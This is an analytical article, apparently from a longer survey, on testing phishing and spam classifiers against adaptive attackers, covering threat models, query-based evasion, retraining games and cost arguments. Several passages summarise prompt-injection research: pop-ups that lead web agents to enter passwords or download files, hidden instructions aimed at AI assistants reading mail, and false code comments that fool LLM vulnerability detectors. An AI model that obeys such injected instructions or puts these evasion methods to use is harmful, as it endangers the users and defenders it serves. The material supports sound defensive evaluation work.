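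AI agents have since weakened the claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defenses for image classifiers without human help. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those from real research code. Success on the exercises was also a poor predictor of success on the real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but 13% and 30% of the real defenses, respectively. These scores date from July 2025, and current models would probably do better.

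Agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), they built stronger white-box attacks on language models by recombining and tuning more than 30 published methods. The paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defense.

Some adaptive attacks can now be automated, but a failed automated attack is still weak evidence of robustness. In mid-2025, almost two thirds of the real defenses in the benchmark withstood the agents, so a provider whose filter also withstood them would have learned little about its robustness.

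*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that read untrusted data, such as email. A language model rewrites an attack to suit each defense, using only a small number of queries. Some of the ten defenses tested still gave protection, especially those that rely on the design of the surrounding system. *APEX* (2026) presents another defense for such agents and reports trying AutoDojo with one model. The automated attack did little better than the original attacks, so *APEX* left that setting out of its adaptive tests and noted that a broader evaluation would need other attack strategies. By Tramèr's check, this was the right way to read the result, because a weak adaptive attack would have made the defense look good without testing it.

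### Spotting an attack by its queries

An attacker who uses feedback from the classifier tends to make each query a slight variation on an earlier one, to learn what a particular change did. A defense can store past queries and look for such a series, even if no single query looks suspicious. Researchers call this kind of defense stateful because its response to an input depends on earlier inputs.

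Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe a defense by Chen and colleagues as the first stateful defense against query-based attacks. It links queries by account or network address, so an attacker with many accounts can split the queries among them. Blacklight, a later defense, compares the content of queries regardless of who sent them and rejects those that match. It reduces each query to short fingerprints to keep the comparison fast. An attack called OARS then used the rejections as feedback, adjusting its queries until they no longer triggered the detector.

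Tsingenopoulos and colleagues removed that signal. When a new query lies close to a known attack query, their defense returns the model's second choice of label, so the attacker receives a false answer that looks like any other. They also let both sides learn. One program adjusts the attacker's settings, such as the step size, by trial and error over many practice attacks, while another adjusts how close a query must be for the defense to count it as part of an attack.

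They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with two existing hard-label attacks. One searches mostly at random, and the other estimates the direction of the decision boundary and follows it. The table gives the share of 100 attacks that succeeded within 5,000 queries.

| Attack | Defense | Random search | Boundary-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
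| Learned settings | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Learned settings | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Learned | 0% | 0% |
| Learned against the finished defense | Learned, then fixed | 30% | 2% |
| Learned, then fixed | Learned against the finished attack | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only standard settings would have concluded that the fixed defense stopped nearly every attack. Better settings raised the random search's success rate from 0% to 93% against this defense, and from 5% to 100% with no defense. Against Blacklight, the random search succeeded 98% of the time with learned settings, compared with 1% for the OARS version.

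These attackers had more help than the query limit suggests. The 5,000 queries cover a single attack and exclude the practice attacks in which the program learned its settings. A phisher with only 100 test messages could not practice on the provider's system and would need a similar one. The stated threat model also assumes that the attacker does not know whether a stateful defense is present. Yet when the defense proved too strong, the researchers gave the attack extra image transformations suited to a similarity-based defense, which the program then tuned.

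All these measurements come from images, and email differs in ways that help both the defender and the attacker. A mail filter gives false answers of this kind with almost no extra effort, because if a similarity check blocks a message that the classifier would have passed, the sender cannot tell which component was responsible. But the defense reduced accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points on ordinary photographs, which rarely resemble each other closely. Legitimate mail is full of near-copies, such as newsletters, invoices and password resets, so a similarity check would probably block more of it.

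A phisher can also rewrite a message completely between queries, unlike an attacker limited to small changes to a photograph. A provider would then miss that the queries are related if it compared only their text, but it could still match whatever the phisher has to reuse, such as the link.

### When the provider retrains

In most of these tests, the attacker moves last, looking for a weakness after the defender has finished the system. In a real mail service, the provider retrains on the attacks it has caught and phishers change their methods in response, so neither side keeps the last move for long. Game theory can show how much the order of moves matters.

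Suppose the provider can train its filter to rely mainly on wording or mainly on links, and a phisher can work on new wording or new links. These invented figures give the share of phishing messages that get through.

| | Phisher changes wording | Phisher changes links |
|---|---|---|
| Filter relies on wording | 60% | 10% |
| Filter relies on links | 20% | 50% |

If the provider moves first and the phisher sees the choice, 60% of phishing messages get through a filter that relies on wording and 50% get through one that relies on links, so the provider should choose links. If the phisher moves first and the provider can respond, the phisher's best option is to change the wording, which gets 20% through. The filters and attacks are the same in both cases, so the difference in results comes from the order of moves.

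The provider can also make its choice unpredictable. If it sends each message at random to one of the two filters, with probability 3/8 for the one that relies on wording, then 35% get through whatever the phisher does:

(3/8 × 60%) + (5/8 × 20%) = (3/8 × 10%) + (5/8 × 50%) = 35%.

Suppose the phisher and the provider take turns responding to each other. The filter relies on wording, so the phisher changes the wording and gets 60% of the phishing emails through. The provider retrains the filter to rely on links, and the rate drops to 20%. The phisher then changes the links, and the rate rises to 50%. The provider goes back to wording, the rate falls to 10%, and the cycle starts again. A test of this filter could produce any of these four figures, depending on when it is run.

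Over the whole cycle, speed decides the outcome. If the provider needs one week to respond and the phisher three, the average is

(60% × 1 + 20% × 3 + 50% × 1 + 10% × 3) / 8 = 25%.

If the phisher needs one week and the provider needs three, it is 45%. In this example, a provider does better than one that randomizes if it reacts faster than its attackers, and worse if it reacts more slowly.

The experiments by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues follow a similar pattern. The random search's success rate rose from 0% to 30% when the attack learned to beat a fixed defense, then fell back to 0% when the defense learned to beat a fixed attack. When both learned at the same time, the random search succeeded at most 5% of the time and the boundary-following attack at most 23%. On images of handwritten digits, the boundary-following attack reached 36%. Success rates leveled off over successive rounds.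 Each side responded only to the opponent's observed behavior and did not plan for its reply, much like a provider that retrains on last month's mail.

Real retraining can also raise the false positive rate, an effect the simple game leaves out. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this for AI agents that operate websites for a user. Their attacker places an innocent-looking pop-up on a page. An agent that clicks it may go on to enter a password, grant a permission or download a file for the attacker. The researchers further trained an existing detector of malicious web content on their attack pages.

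| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, agent sees only a screenshot | 91.5% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, agent also reads page elements | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, agent sees only a screenshot | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, agent also reads page elements | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The detector had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general. No mail provider could accept false alarms at that rate, and raising the threshold to bring the rate back to 1.1% would let some of the attacks through again. A fair test of retraining therefore compares the old and new models at the same false positive rate.

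The success rates in the table were also measured on the benchmark's fixed attack pages, so they don't show how well an attacker would do after adapting to the retrained detector. By the standard of Athalye and colleagues, the retrained detector is a new defense and needs to be tested against a new adaptive attack.

Retraining the classifier makes earlier test results less reliable for a phisher who adapts to feedback. The provider may install a new model after the phisher has used 60 of 100 test messages to learn what gets through. If the new model makes many of the same mistakes, most of what the phisher learned will still apply. Otherwise, the phisher must either start again with the remaining 40 messages or rely on results that may be out of date. A claim based on a query budget should therefore specify whether the model stays the same while the attacker uses that budget.

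### Two specifications of an adaptive attacker

Tsingenopoulos et al. and Zhang et al. both call their attackers adaptive, and neither attacker has access to the model's weights, but the two attackers otherwise have little in common.

| | Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | Does not know whether one is present | Knows its inputs, prompts and decision rules |
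| Feedback | A label, which may be false | The defense's explanations or full response, or the agent's responses and actions |
| Budget | Up to 5,000 queries per image | Up to 10 rounds per page |
| Permitted changes | Any change to the image, kept as small as possible | Wording and look of the pop-up, and look of the page behind it |
| Defender's response | May learn during the attack | None, apart from the separate retraining test |

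The ten-round limit is less strict than it sounds, because each round is a complete run of the agent with up to 8 or 12 steps, and the response can include the defense's explanation of what it flagged. Mail filters rarely give senders such explanations, so a phisher would learn much less from ten attempts.

Zhang and colleagues used a small language model to rewrite the pop-ups between rounds, then ran each selected page three more times to reduce the effect of lucky successes. On average, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent. That average is weak evidence of the value of adapting, because the fixed pages had already succeeded at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 combinations of defense and agent, leaving almost no room to improve. In such cases, Tramèr's check cannot distinguish a good adaptive attack from a bad one.

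The adaptive attack's advantage was clearest against defenses that had worked on the fixed attack. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, held the fixed attack's success rate to 15.9% on agents that also read page elements and 24.3% on agents that see only a screenshot. The adaptive attack raised those rates to 80.6% and 78.3%. A defense that gives the agent examples of safe behavior lost about half its effect on screenshot-only agents, where the attack's success rate rose from 36.9% to 69.8%.

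A query limit may also restrict this attacker less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues optimized pages against one agent, then tested selected pages on two others with the same defenses, without further queries. The attacks succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on average. As with a surrogate model, an attacker who has a copy of the defense can do all the adapting on that copy, without querying the target.

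## Real attackers or the worst case

Researchers can easily simulate an attacker who refines each attempt against a private copy of the defense, but real phishers may rarely do this. Some researchers conclude that defenders should model attackers on the behavior investigators observe. Others would assume the strongest attacker the situation allows, even if no one has seen one.

### The two arguments

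The realist argument has three premises:

1. Attackers want a return on their effort, so they use the cheapest method that works.
2. Evidence from the field shows them using simple methods, such as blurring a logo.
3. Defenders have limited budgets and gain most by preparing for likely attacks.

The fullest argument for planning around real attackers comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper whose contributors included staff of Meta and Norton. The title refers to gradient-based attacks, the standard laboratory method. The paper concludes that defenders should deal with simple attacks first and add protection against sophisticated ones only when they have reason to expect them.

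The worst-case argument also has three premises:

1. Attackers use simple methods because those still work, and will change once they stop working.
2. Nobody knows what future attackers will do, and a defense has to withstand them too, as Athalye and colleagues stress.
3. A defense that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands every weaker one, so only a strong assumed attacker sets a limit on what unknown attackers can achieve.

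It concludes that defenders should test against the strongest attacker they can construct.

The first premises of the two arguments are compatible. An attacker who always picks the working method that takes the least money and effort will switch when that method fails. The two sides disagree about how soon that happens, how much money and effort the next method takes, and whether anyone can carry out the test that the worst-case argument calls for.

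### Pages that a detector was unsure about

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures at the time. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector examines screenshots of web pages with a group of image classifiers, each with its own task, such as recognizing logos or finding login forms. It gives each page a confidence score and refers uncertain cases to human analysts.

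In July 2022, the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The study covered the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. Two of the researchers checked screenshots of the uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model misclassify them. They stopped after 4,600 screenshots, when they had 100 candidates. The rest of those screenshots merely differed from the detector's training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

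The most common alterations among the 100 pages were a different style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the name, 13 left out the logo, and some combined several changes. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires knowledge of the model.

The way the researchers chose these pages weakens the evidence for the second realist premise. Pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless never reached the analysts, so they could not be in the sample. Suppose the detector blocks pages that score 0.5 or more and refers those between 0.3 and 0.7 to analysts. If an attacker stops revising a page when it scores 0.45, the page ends up in the sample, but if the attacker continues until it scores 0.05, it does not. The sample therefore probably contains too few of the most successful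 evasions, whatever method produced them.

The visual inspection may have narrowed the sample further. Gradient-based attacks often make changes too small to see, so a page altered that way could pass for ordinary phishing, while a blurred logo is much easier to spot.

Even a visible change does not show how the attacker arrived at it. A phisher could decide how far to blur a logo by guessing, by testing versions on the detector, or by computing gradients on a surrogate model. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could be certain only by asking the attacker. On their conference poster, they write, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients", and add that they cannot prove it yet.

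Later papers have been less careful. Yuan and colleagues, who used some of the 100 pages in their user study, describe the roughly 9,000 uncertain cases as pages that the detector missed, although the original study says only that the detector was unsure. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and others for the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It argues, partly on that basis, that most defenses against such attacks bring little benefit in that field. The lack of evidence is weak support for that conclusion if nobody could recognize such an attack from its result.

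*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) avoids the problem of the uncertain cases by manually analyzing 6,000 actual detection failures. It also found relatively simple strategies, such as removing the logo that a detector needs to identify the brand. This strengthens the second premise, although a careless phisher who knew nothing about detectors may also leave out the logo.

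Gradients matter less for a black-box phisher than the title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" suggests. Nasr and colleagues respond to the argument that real attackers don't use gradients by noting that an attacker could instead try random changes, keep the best, and otherwise follow much the same strategy. A provider mainly needs to know whether phishers search systematically and use feedback, and the 100 phishing pages in the "Real Attackers" study do not show whether they do.

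### Facebook's four layers

The realists also object that laboratory attacks target a model on its own. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam defenses work, using the example of someone who tries to post a forbidden image with a link. The attempt has to pass four layers:

1. The automation layer asks whether a script or bot is acting. It stops attackers who send many queries in a short time.
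2. The access layer asks whether the account is genuine or whether someone has faked or stolen it.
3. The activity layer looks for behavior unlike that of ordinary users, such as unusually fast posting.
4. The application layer classifies the content itself. The deep learning models that researchers usually attack belong here.

Another component selects the response, such as removing the post, banning the user, showing a test for bots, or waiting. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The layers also share information. If the evidence at the access layer is too weak to block a suspicious account, the activity layer may allow that account fewer actions.

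This makes a long series of queries to the content classifier much harder than in a laboratory. The account gives no success rates, so it does not show how often attackers get through. Attackers may have more resources than the realist argument suggests. *Facebook Immune System*, an older paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla on the company's defenses, describes attackers as well funded, with full-time skilled workers, compromised accounts and access to global botnets. Such an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

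A mail provider has equivalents of some of these layers, such as sender reputation, but it sees less of a sender's behavior. Facebook can watch an account from the day it opens, whereas a mail provider often receives messages from servers it does not control and knows only what those servers have sent to its own users.

### A contest that rewarded few queries

In August and September 2021, several companies ran a contest in evading phishing detectors. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter them so that they looked the same but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors. Each page that got past a detector earned one point, for a maximum of 70. Ties went to the team that used fewer queries. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, nine participants entered and four reached 70 points.

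| Final rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, watched the public ranking and finished on the last day. They considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month before anyone else. The fourth-placed team probably automated its search and spent little human effort on it.

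Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone do not measure what an attack costs. They put the winners' effort at eight times that of the third-placed contestant. Two people for 42 days is actually seven times one person for 12, and nobody recorded the hours worked, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a query cost 10 cents and a day of skilled work $300, the 9,374 queries that separated third place from fourth would cost about as much as three days' work. An automated attack that used that many extra queries but saved more than three days' work would be cheaper. The query cost formula that Debenedetti and colleagues use leaves out labor.

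The contest also supports the worst-case side. One motivated person with no access to the models' internals got all ten pages past all seven detectors within 12 days. The contestant saw exact scores and faced no sender checks or blocklists, so a phisher would need longer, but not necessarily a better method.

The 2020 malware contest shows that an attacker may need little sophistication. The winning defense included a layer designed for attackers who query the detector repeatedly, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by repackaging the malware in a simple way, so they had no reason to try anything harder.

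### What researchers study and what practitioners report

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined every paper on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. There were 88 such papers out of 1,549, according to their slides.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Considers only deep learning | 89% |
| Focuses on attacks, not defenses | 72% |
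| Tests on image data | 63% |
| Tests on a real deployed system | 20% |
| Tests on malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Never mentions costs | 27% |

Only three papers gave any cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. Together, the papers leave out much of what a mail provider faces, though Apruzzese and colleagues do not think the individual papers are wrong.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, go further, arguing that the field judges attacks too leniently and defenses too strictly. A new defense has to protect an isolated model against an attacker with unlimited queries and against attacks not yet invented, while a new attack only has to work under whatever assumptions its designers choose.

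The main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to hide an improper one. All of these covering requests went undetected when the attacker had the whole access log, but only 25% did when the attacker had about 30% of it. Thirty percent of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Anyone with the access the attack requires would probably have an easier way to steal the records.

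Surveys of practitioners partly support modeling real attackers rather than the worst case. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. All six kinds of attack they considered, including evasion, were possible in some of these systems. But research papers often assumed more queries than the systems would allow. Outsiders tended to be able either to query the model and see its outputs, or to do neither.

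These results count against threat models at either extreme, because black-box evasion is a practical possibility but an attacker with hundreds of thousands of queries is unusual. Grosse and colleagues point out that some attacks need few queries, and since their survey it has become practical to test query-efficient text attacks at 100 queries. The participants volunteered through professional networks and worked on many kinds of AI, so the survey is weak evidence about mail filters in particular.

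A survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), a study of deployed systems with millions of users, also concludes that the adversarial examples researchers usually study are not a significant concern in practice. Both findings describe attacks people had noticed at the time. A company can easily overlook a successful evasion because the filter classifies it as a legitimate message.

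### What attackers did in 2026

Reports from 2026 show that attackers plan for filters and other software, often using old methods. The security company Barracuda reported over a million emails padded with harmless text. Microsoft wrote about invisible characters in *ASCII smuggling crosses over...* in September 2026. Attackers have also hidden instructions to AI assistants in text.

Padding is a version of the method that Lowd and Meek simulated about twenty years earlier. Harmless filler does nothing to persuade a recipient, so the senders presumably had a filter in mind, which makes them defense-aware in a weak sense. The number of emails doesn't show whether the senders tested different fillers and kept what worked or used a tool that pads everything, nor how many of the emails reached an inbox without anyone recognizing them as phishing.

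Attackers can insert invisible characters into a message so that the filter processes different text from what the recipient sees. Unlike typos, these characters do not necessarily make the message less convincing. An attacker who uses them understands this difference but does not need to know anything about a particular classifier.

Hidden instructions are the clearest sign that attackers adapt as the software people use changes, because these instructions had no purpose until people gave AI assistants access to their mail and documents. They are evidence that someone evaded a phishing classifier only if the assistant was deciding which messages to block.

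As the realists would expect, none of these methods requires gradients or a surrogate model. But attackers extended their methods when a new target appeared, which fits the worst-case view. The reports don't show how much further attackers would go if the simple methods stopped working.

### When the simple method stops working

An example with invented figures shows why we can learn little about that from field evidence. A phisher sends 1,000 messages. One in ten recipients of a delivered message falls for it, and the phisher makes $200 from each victim. If the phisher changes nothing, 50 messages are delivered, as in the running example, and the phisher makes $1,000. A simple change that costs $100 gets 400 messages delivered, and so does a systematic search for better wording that costs $3,000.

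| Method | Profit while the simple change works | Profit after the provider blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Simple change | $7,900 | $900 |
| Systematic search | $5,000 | $5,000 |

As long as a simple change gets past the classifier, phishers use it, and investigators find only simple attacks, whether a black-box search for an evasion would cost $300 or $30,000. Field evidence therefore shows which method is cheapest under the current defenses, but not how much more the next cheapest would cost.

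Once the provider blocks the simple change, this phisher switches to the search. The phisher's profit falls, but the number of victims stays at 40. The search brings in $7 more per message sent than making no change, so it pays for itself only in campaigns of more than about 430 messages. Blocking the simple change therefore protects the targets of smaller campaigns but not those of larger ones. To predict the result for real mail, a provider would need to know the cost of the second-cheapest method, which field studies rarely measure.

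Practitioners and researchers often have different attackers in mind when they argue about threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a July 2022 exchange between Battista Biggio, an academic researcher, and Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. Berlin asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when many more common attacks already evaded detection. Biggio answered that such research helps make attacks harder. Berlin replied that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale, and the attacker would have to rebuild the tool.

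Berlin's argument is much stronger for large campaigns than for targeted fraud. A large campaign gives a security company many samples to study, while a single message to a finance director gives it only one, perhaps after the money has been stolen. In targeted fraud, the attacker may also need an evasion to work only once.

Berlin also argued that the main expense of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not the optimization. For phishing text, language models are most likely to reduce that engineering expense, since they can write hundreds of different messages with the same request. If the search in the example cost $300 instead of $3,000, it would pay for itself in campaigns of more than 43 messages.

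Evasion can still take money and effort even when phishing messages are easy to write. The rewrites that Hakim and colleagues tested did not lower recall, so varying the wording may not be enough unless the attacker also searches for wording that gets past the classifier. The phisher must also pay for servers, domains and test accounts, and must collect the stolen money. Language models weaken the first realist premise most where skilled labor was the main obstacle. Agents that design attacks automatically could have a larger effect, because they would reduce the work of searching as well as writing.

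### Whether anyone can find the worst case

The worst-case argument depends on someone testing the strongest attacker. For images, researchers usually made this manageable by allowing only small changes to each pixel. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

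Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised a related objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019), they recommend that researchers present work on small changes as a contribution to machine learning in general, and develop new abstractions for realistic threat models. Carlini (2021), a leading designer of worst-case attacks, lists malware as a setting where limits on the size of changes "don't matter" and attackers can barely query the classifier. A phisher can rewrite a message completely, so even the strongest attack restricted to small changes does not test the worst case for phishing.

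Without the limit, the search becomes enormous. A 100-word message with five acceptable alternatives for each word has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, possible versions, even without reordering the words. For a filter that adds up word weights, a tester can find the lowest score by choosing the lowest-weighted alternative for each word, which takes 500 comparisons. This shortcut fails for a neural network because the effect of one word depends on the others.

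Rando and colleagues call searching the space of possible text "impractical" and report that people still found worse failures in language models than automated attacks did. Both remarks concern general-purpose language models, where even the definition of a harmful answer is disputed. The researchers give misclassified spam as an example of the older, better-defined kind of problem. Phishing has features of both kinds of problem, because a tester can easily check whether the filter delivered a message but cannot list every text that would defraud someone.

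This weakens the third premise of the worst-case argument. A defense that withstands the strongest possible attacker also withstands weaker ones, but a test uses only the strongest attacker that someone has managed to build. If a test attack gets 30% of the messages through, the filter can withstand every permitted revision for at most 70% of them. If the attack gets nothing through, the share of messages for which the filter withstands every revision may still be zero, because a better attack may exist. Strong attacks can therefore disprove claims of robustness, but they cannot establish a limit on what an unknown attacker could achieve.

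### Putting a price on the attack

A possible compromise is to include costs in the threat model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) do this from the defender's side in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust model of accuracy A − z, when a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a.

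The expected costs per input are

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

If the two kinds of error do equal harm, the robust model is worth choosing when z < pA, where z is the accuracy it gives up, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be above 94.05%. Raff and colleagues add that training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and they advise most companies against training one.

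They acknowledge that the result depends on the relative cost of an attack and on how often attacks happen. With r = c_a/c_n, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model is worth choosing even at 86.3% accuracy, and if it does a hundred times as much, even at 47.3%. Stolen passwords can easily do far more harm than a delayed newsletter, so a mail provider should not rely on the result that assumes equal harm.

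Overall accuracy also doesn't show how rare phishing is. Suppose a robust classifier doubles the running example's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, but catches 95% of evasive phishing, while the ordinary classifier catches none of it. If 5% of a million messages are phishing, the robust classifier blocks 950 more legitimate messages. If a missed phishing message and a wrongly blocked message do equal harm, the robust classifier is worth using when more than 2% of the phishing is evasive. If only 0.05% of messages are phishing, it blocks about 1,000 more legitimate messages and stops at most 475 more phishing messages. Even if all the phishing were evasive, a missed phishing message would have to do more than twice as much harm as a wrongly blocked message for the robust classifier to be worth using.

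Apruzzese and colleagues propose a broader procedure, in which the defender first estimates how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the cost of the attack, including people's time. Likelihood and potential damage together give the risk, and the defender adopts a countermeasure if the risk justifies its cost. They accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but want more work on defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Some consider such defenses a breach of Kerckhoffs' principle.

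The procedure has an advantage over both arguments because it makes defenders state what they believe about the attacker's costs. For example, a provider could write that it leaves out systematic search because it thinks the search costs more than $3,000 per campaign. It would then know which new evidence should change its decision.

The cost estimates are the weakest part, because defenders do not see what attackers spend and published research offers few figures for the labor involved. Costs can also differ greatly between attackers. The first criminal to develop a method pays for all the work, but later ones may only have to buy a toolkit, such as the $5,000 one that Varonis described. An estimate based on the developer's labor would make the attack look too expensive for most phishers just as it was becoming common.

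A second objection is that the likelihood of an attack depends on the defense. Raff and colleagues treat this likelihood, p, as fixed, but a provider that does nothing about an easy evasion gives more phishers a reason to use it. Suppose the robust model is 92% accurate and both kinds of error are equally harmful. The ordinary model is the better choice when 1% of inputs are attacks, but the robust one is better above about 3.2%. If choosing the ordinary model pushes the rate from 1% to 5%, the robust model becomes the better choice. The provider therefore has to estimate how attackers would respond to each option, and uncertainty about that response is what leads the worst-case side to assume a strong attacker.

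Rare attacks that cause very large losses are hard to assess with any calculation based on likelihood. The procedure proposed by Apruzzese and colleagues rates an unlikely but very damaging attack as a moderate risk, and the case for a countermeasure as only a "maybe". The provider may have no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of a fraudulent payment request to one finance director, while the possible gain could justify months of work by the attacker.

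## Writing the threat model and testing against it

Even if a provider cannot predict how attackers will respond to its filter, it can specify one attacker, test the filter against that attacker and report the result. The specification must be complete enough that two testers would run roughly the same test. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attacker who can write any email text, including reworded phishing, hidden instructions and impersonation of people in authority, and states that the system does not verify who sent the email. But it does not limit how many emails the attacker may send or specify what the attacker learns from each, so one tester could allow a single attempt and another 10,000.

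### A threat model for the mail provider

The provider in the running example could claim that, with the text classifier running at a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker within the stated limits can get at most 10% of the phishing messages the system blocks into an inbox and keep them there for 24 hours. All the numbers in the table are hypothetical. The last column gives the kind of evidence that would justify them for a real provider.

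| Part | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a message that asks for a password into users' inboxes, where it stays for 24 hours | Incident reports, and how soon recipients open their mail |
| Allowed changes | Any wording, layout or sending server, as long as the message keeps its request and a working link | Changes between versions of campaigns the provider has caught |
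| Feedback | 10 mailboxes that show only whether a message arrived, and in which folder | Groups of linked accounts the provider has closed, and an audit of headers and error messages for leaked scores |
| Queries | 200 test messages across all accounts and servers, at most 50 of them flagged | Delivery logs, published attacks, and the provider's penalties for flagged mail |
| Defender's response | Retraining every week, with the model unchanged in between | The provider's release log |

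The attacker's knowledge, item by item, is as follows:

- Known: the order of the checks, the type of model, the existence and general method of the similarity check, and the retraining schedule.
- Estimated: the training data and the features, from public email collections and published models.
- Unknown: the parameters, the threshold, the reputation scores and customers' own rules.

The attacker may also search on surrogate models without limit.

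Published attacks give some basis for the 200-query limit. In the phishing experiments of *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, one attack averaged between 138 and 326 queries per input, depending on the configuration. Because 200 falls inside that range, a modest change in the limit could alter the result, so the provider should also test at 100 and 400.

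The limit of 50 flagged messages assumes that the attacker can afford ten servers and loses each one after five flagged messages. The provider sets the five-message threshold but has to estimate the number of servers from past campaigns and server prices.

At a 95% block rate, the attacker reaches that limit after about 53 queries. An attacker can use all 200 queries only if at most a quarter of them are flagged.

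The 10% in the claim is the harm the provider will accept, and it needs a different kind of justification. In the earlier example of a million messages, 5% of them phishing, the classifier misses 2,500. If every phisher adapted and got 10% of the blocked messages through, users would receive another 4,750, nearly tripling the number of phishing messages that reach them.

A classifier that is retrained weekly needs two measurements. The tester attacks one fixed version, then reruns the messages that got through against the next week's version. If 40 messages got through on Friday and 30 of them still do on Monday, the attacker keeps three quarters of the evasions without further work.

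### A ladder of attackers

Li and colleagues test attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker sees only the system's decision. The second also knows the questions the system asks about each input. The researchers consider this level the realistic default because one vendor publishes its recommended questions. The most informed attacker buys access to the same product and searches offline.

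Testing a defense against a series of attackers, from weak to strong, helps show what the defense depends on. For the mail provider, the series could have four steps. The filter passes a step if no more than 10% of the blocked messages get through.

| Attacker | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| No queries: prepares messages in advance and sends each once | The filter stops these prepared messages | Even an attacker without feedback can evade the filter |
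| Limited queries: 200 messages, at most 50 flagged, no knowledge of the defense | The filter withstands the trial and error tested | Feedback is enough, without knowledge of the defense |
| Limited queries plus knowledge of the defense | The provider's claim, as far as the attacks tried can support it | The claim is false |
| Full knowledge, including parameters and threshold, with unlimited queries to a private copy | The filter may not need its secrets or query limits | The filter depends on secrets, query limits or both |

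Each attacker in the table can do everything the previous one can, so a failure at any of the first three steps disproves the provider's claim. Passing the first two gives the claim very little support. Carlini and colleagues describe withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defense as a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defense will withstand other attackers.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) show in *ALIBI* how much it can matter whether the attacker can respond to a defense. They added false comments to code, explaining why it was safe, to fool language models that look for software vulnerabilities. One defense had the model first analyze the code without comments. When they replayed old comments against one detector with this defense, 18% of the vulnerabilities it had previously caught got through, and 50% did after the attacker revised the comments.

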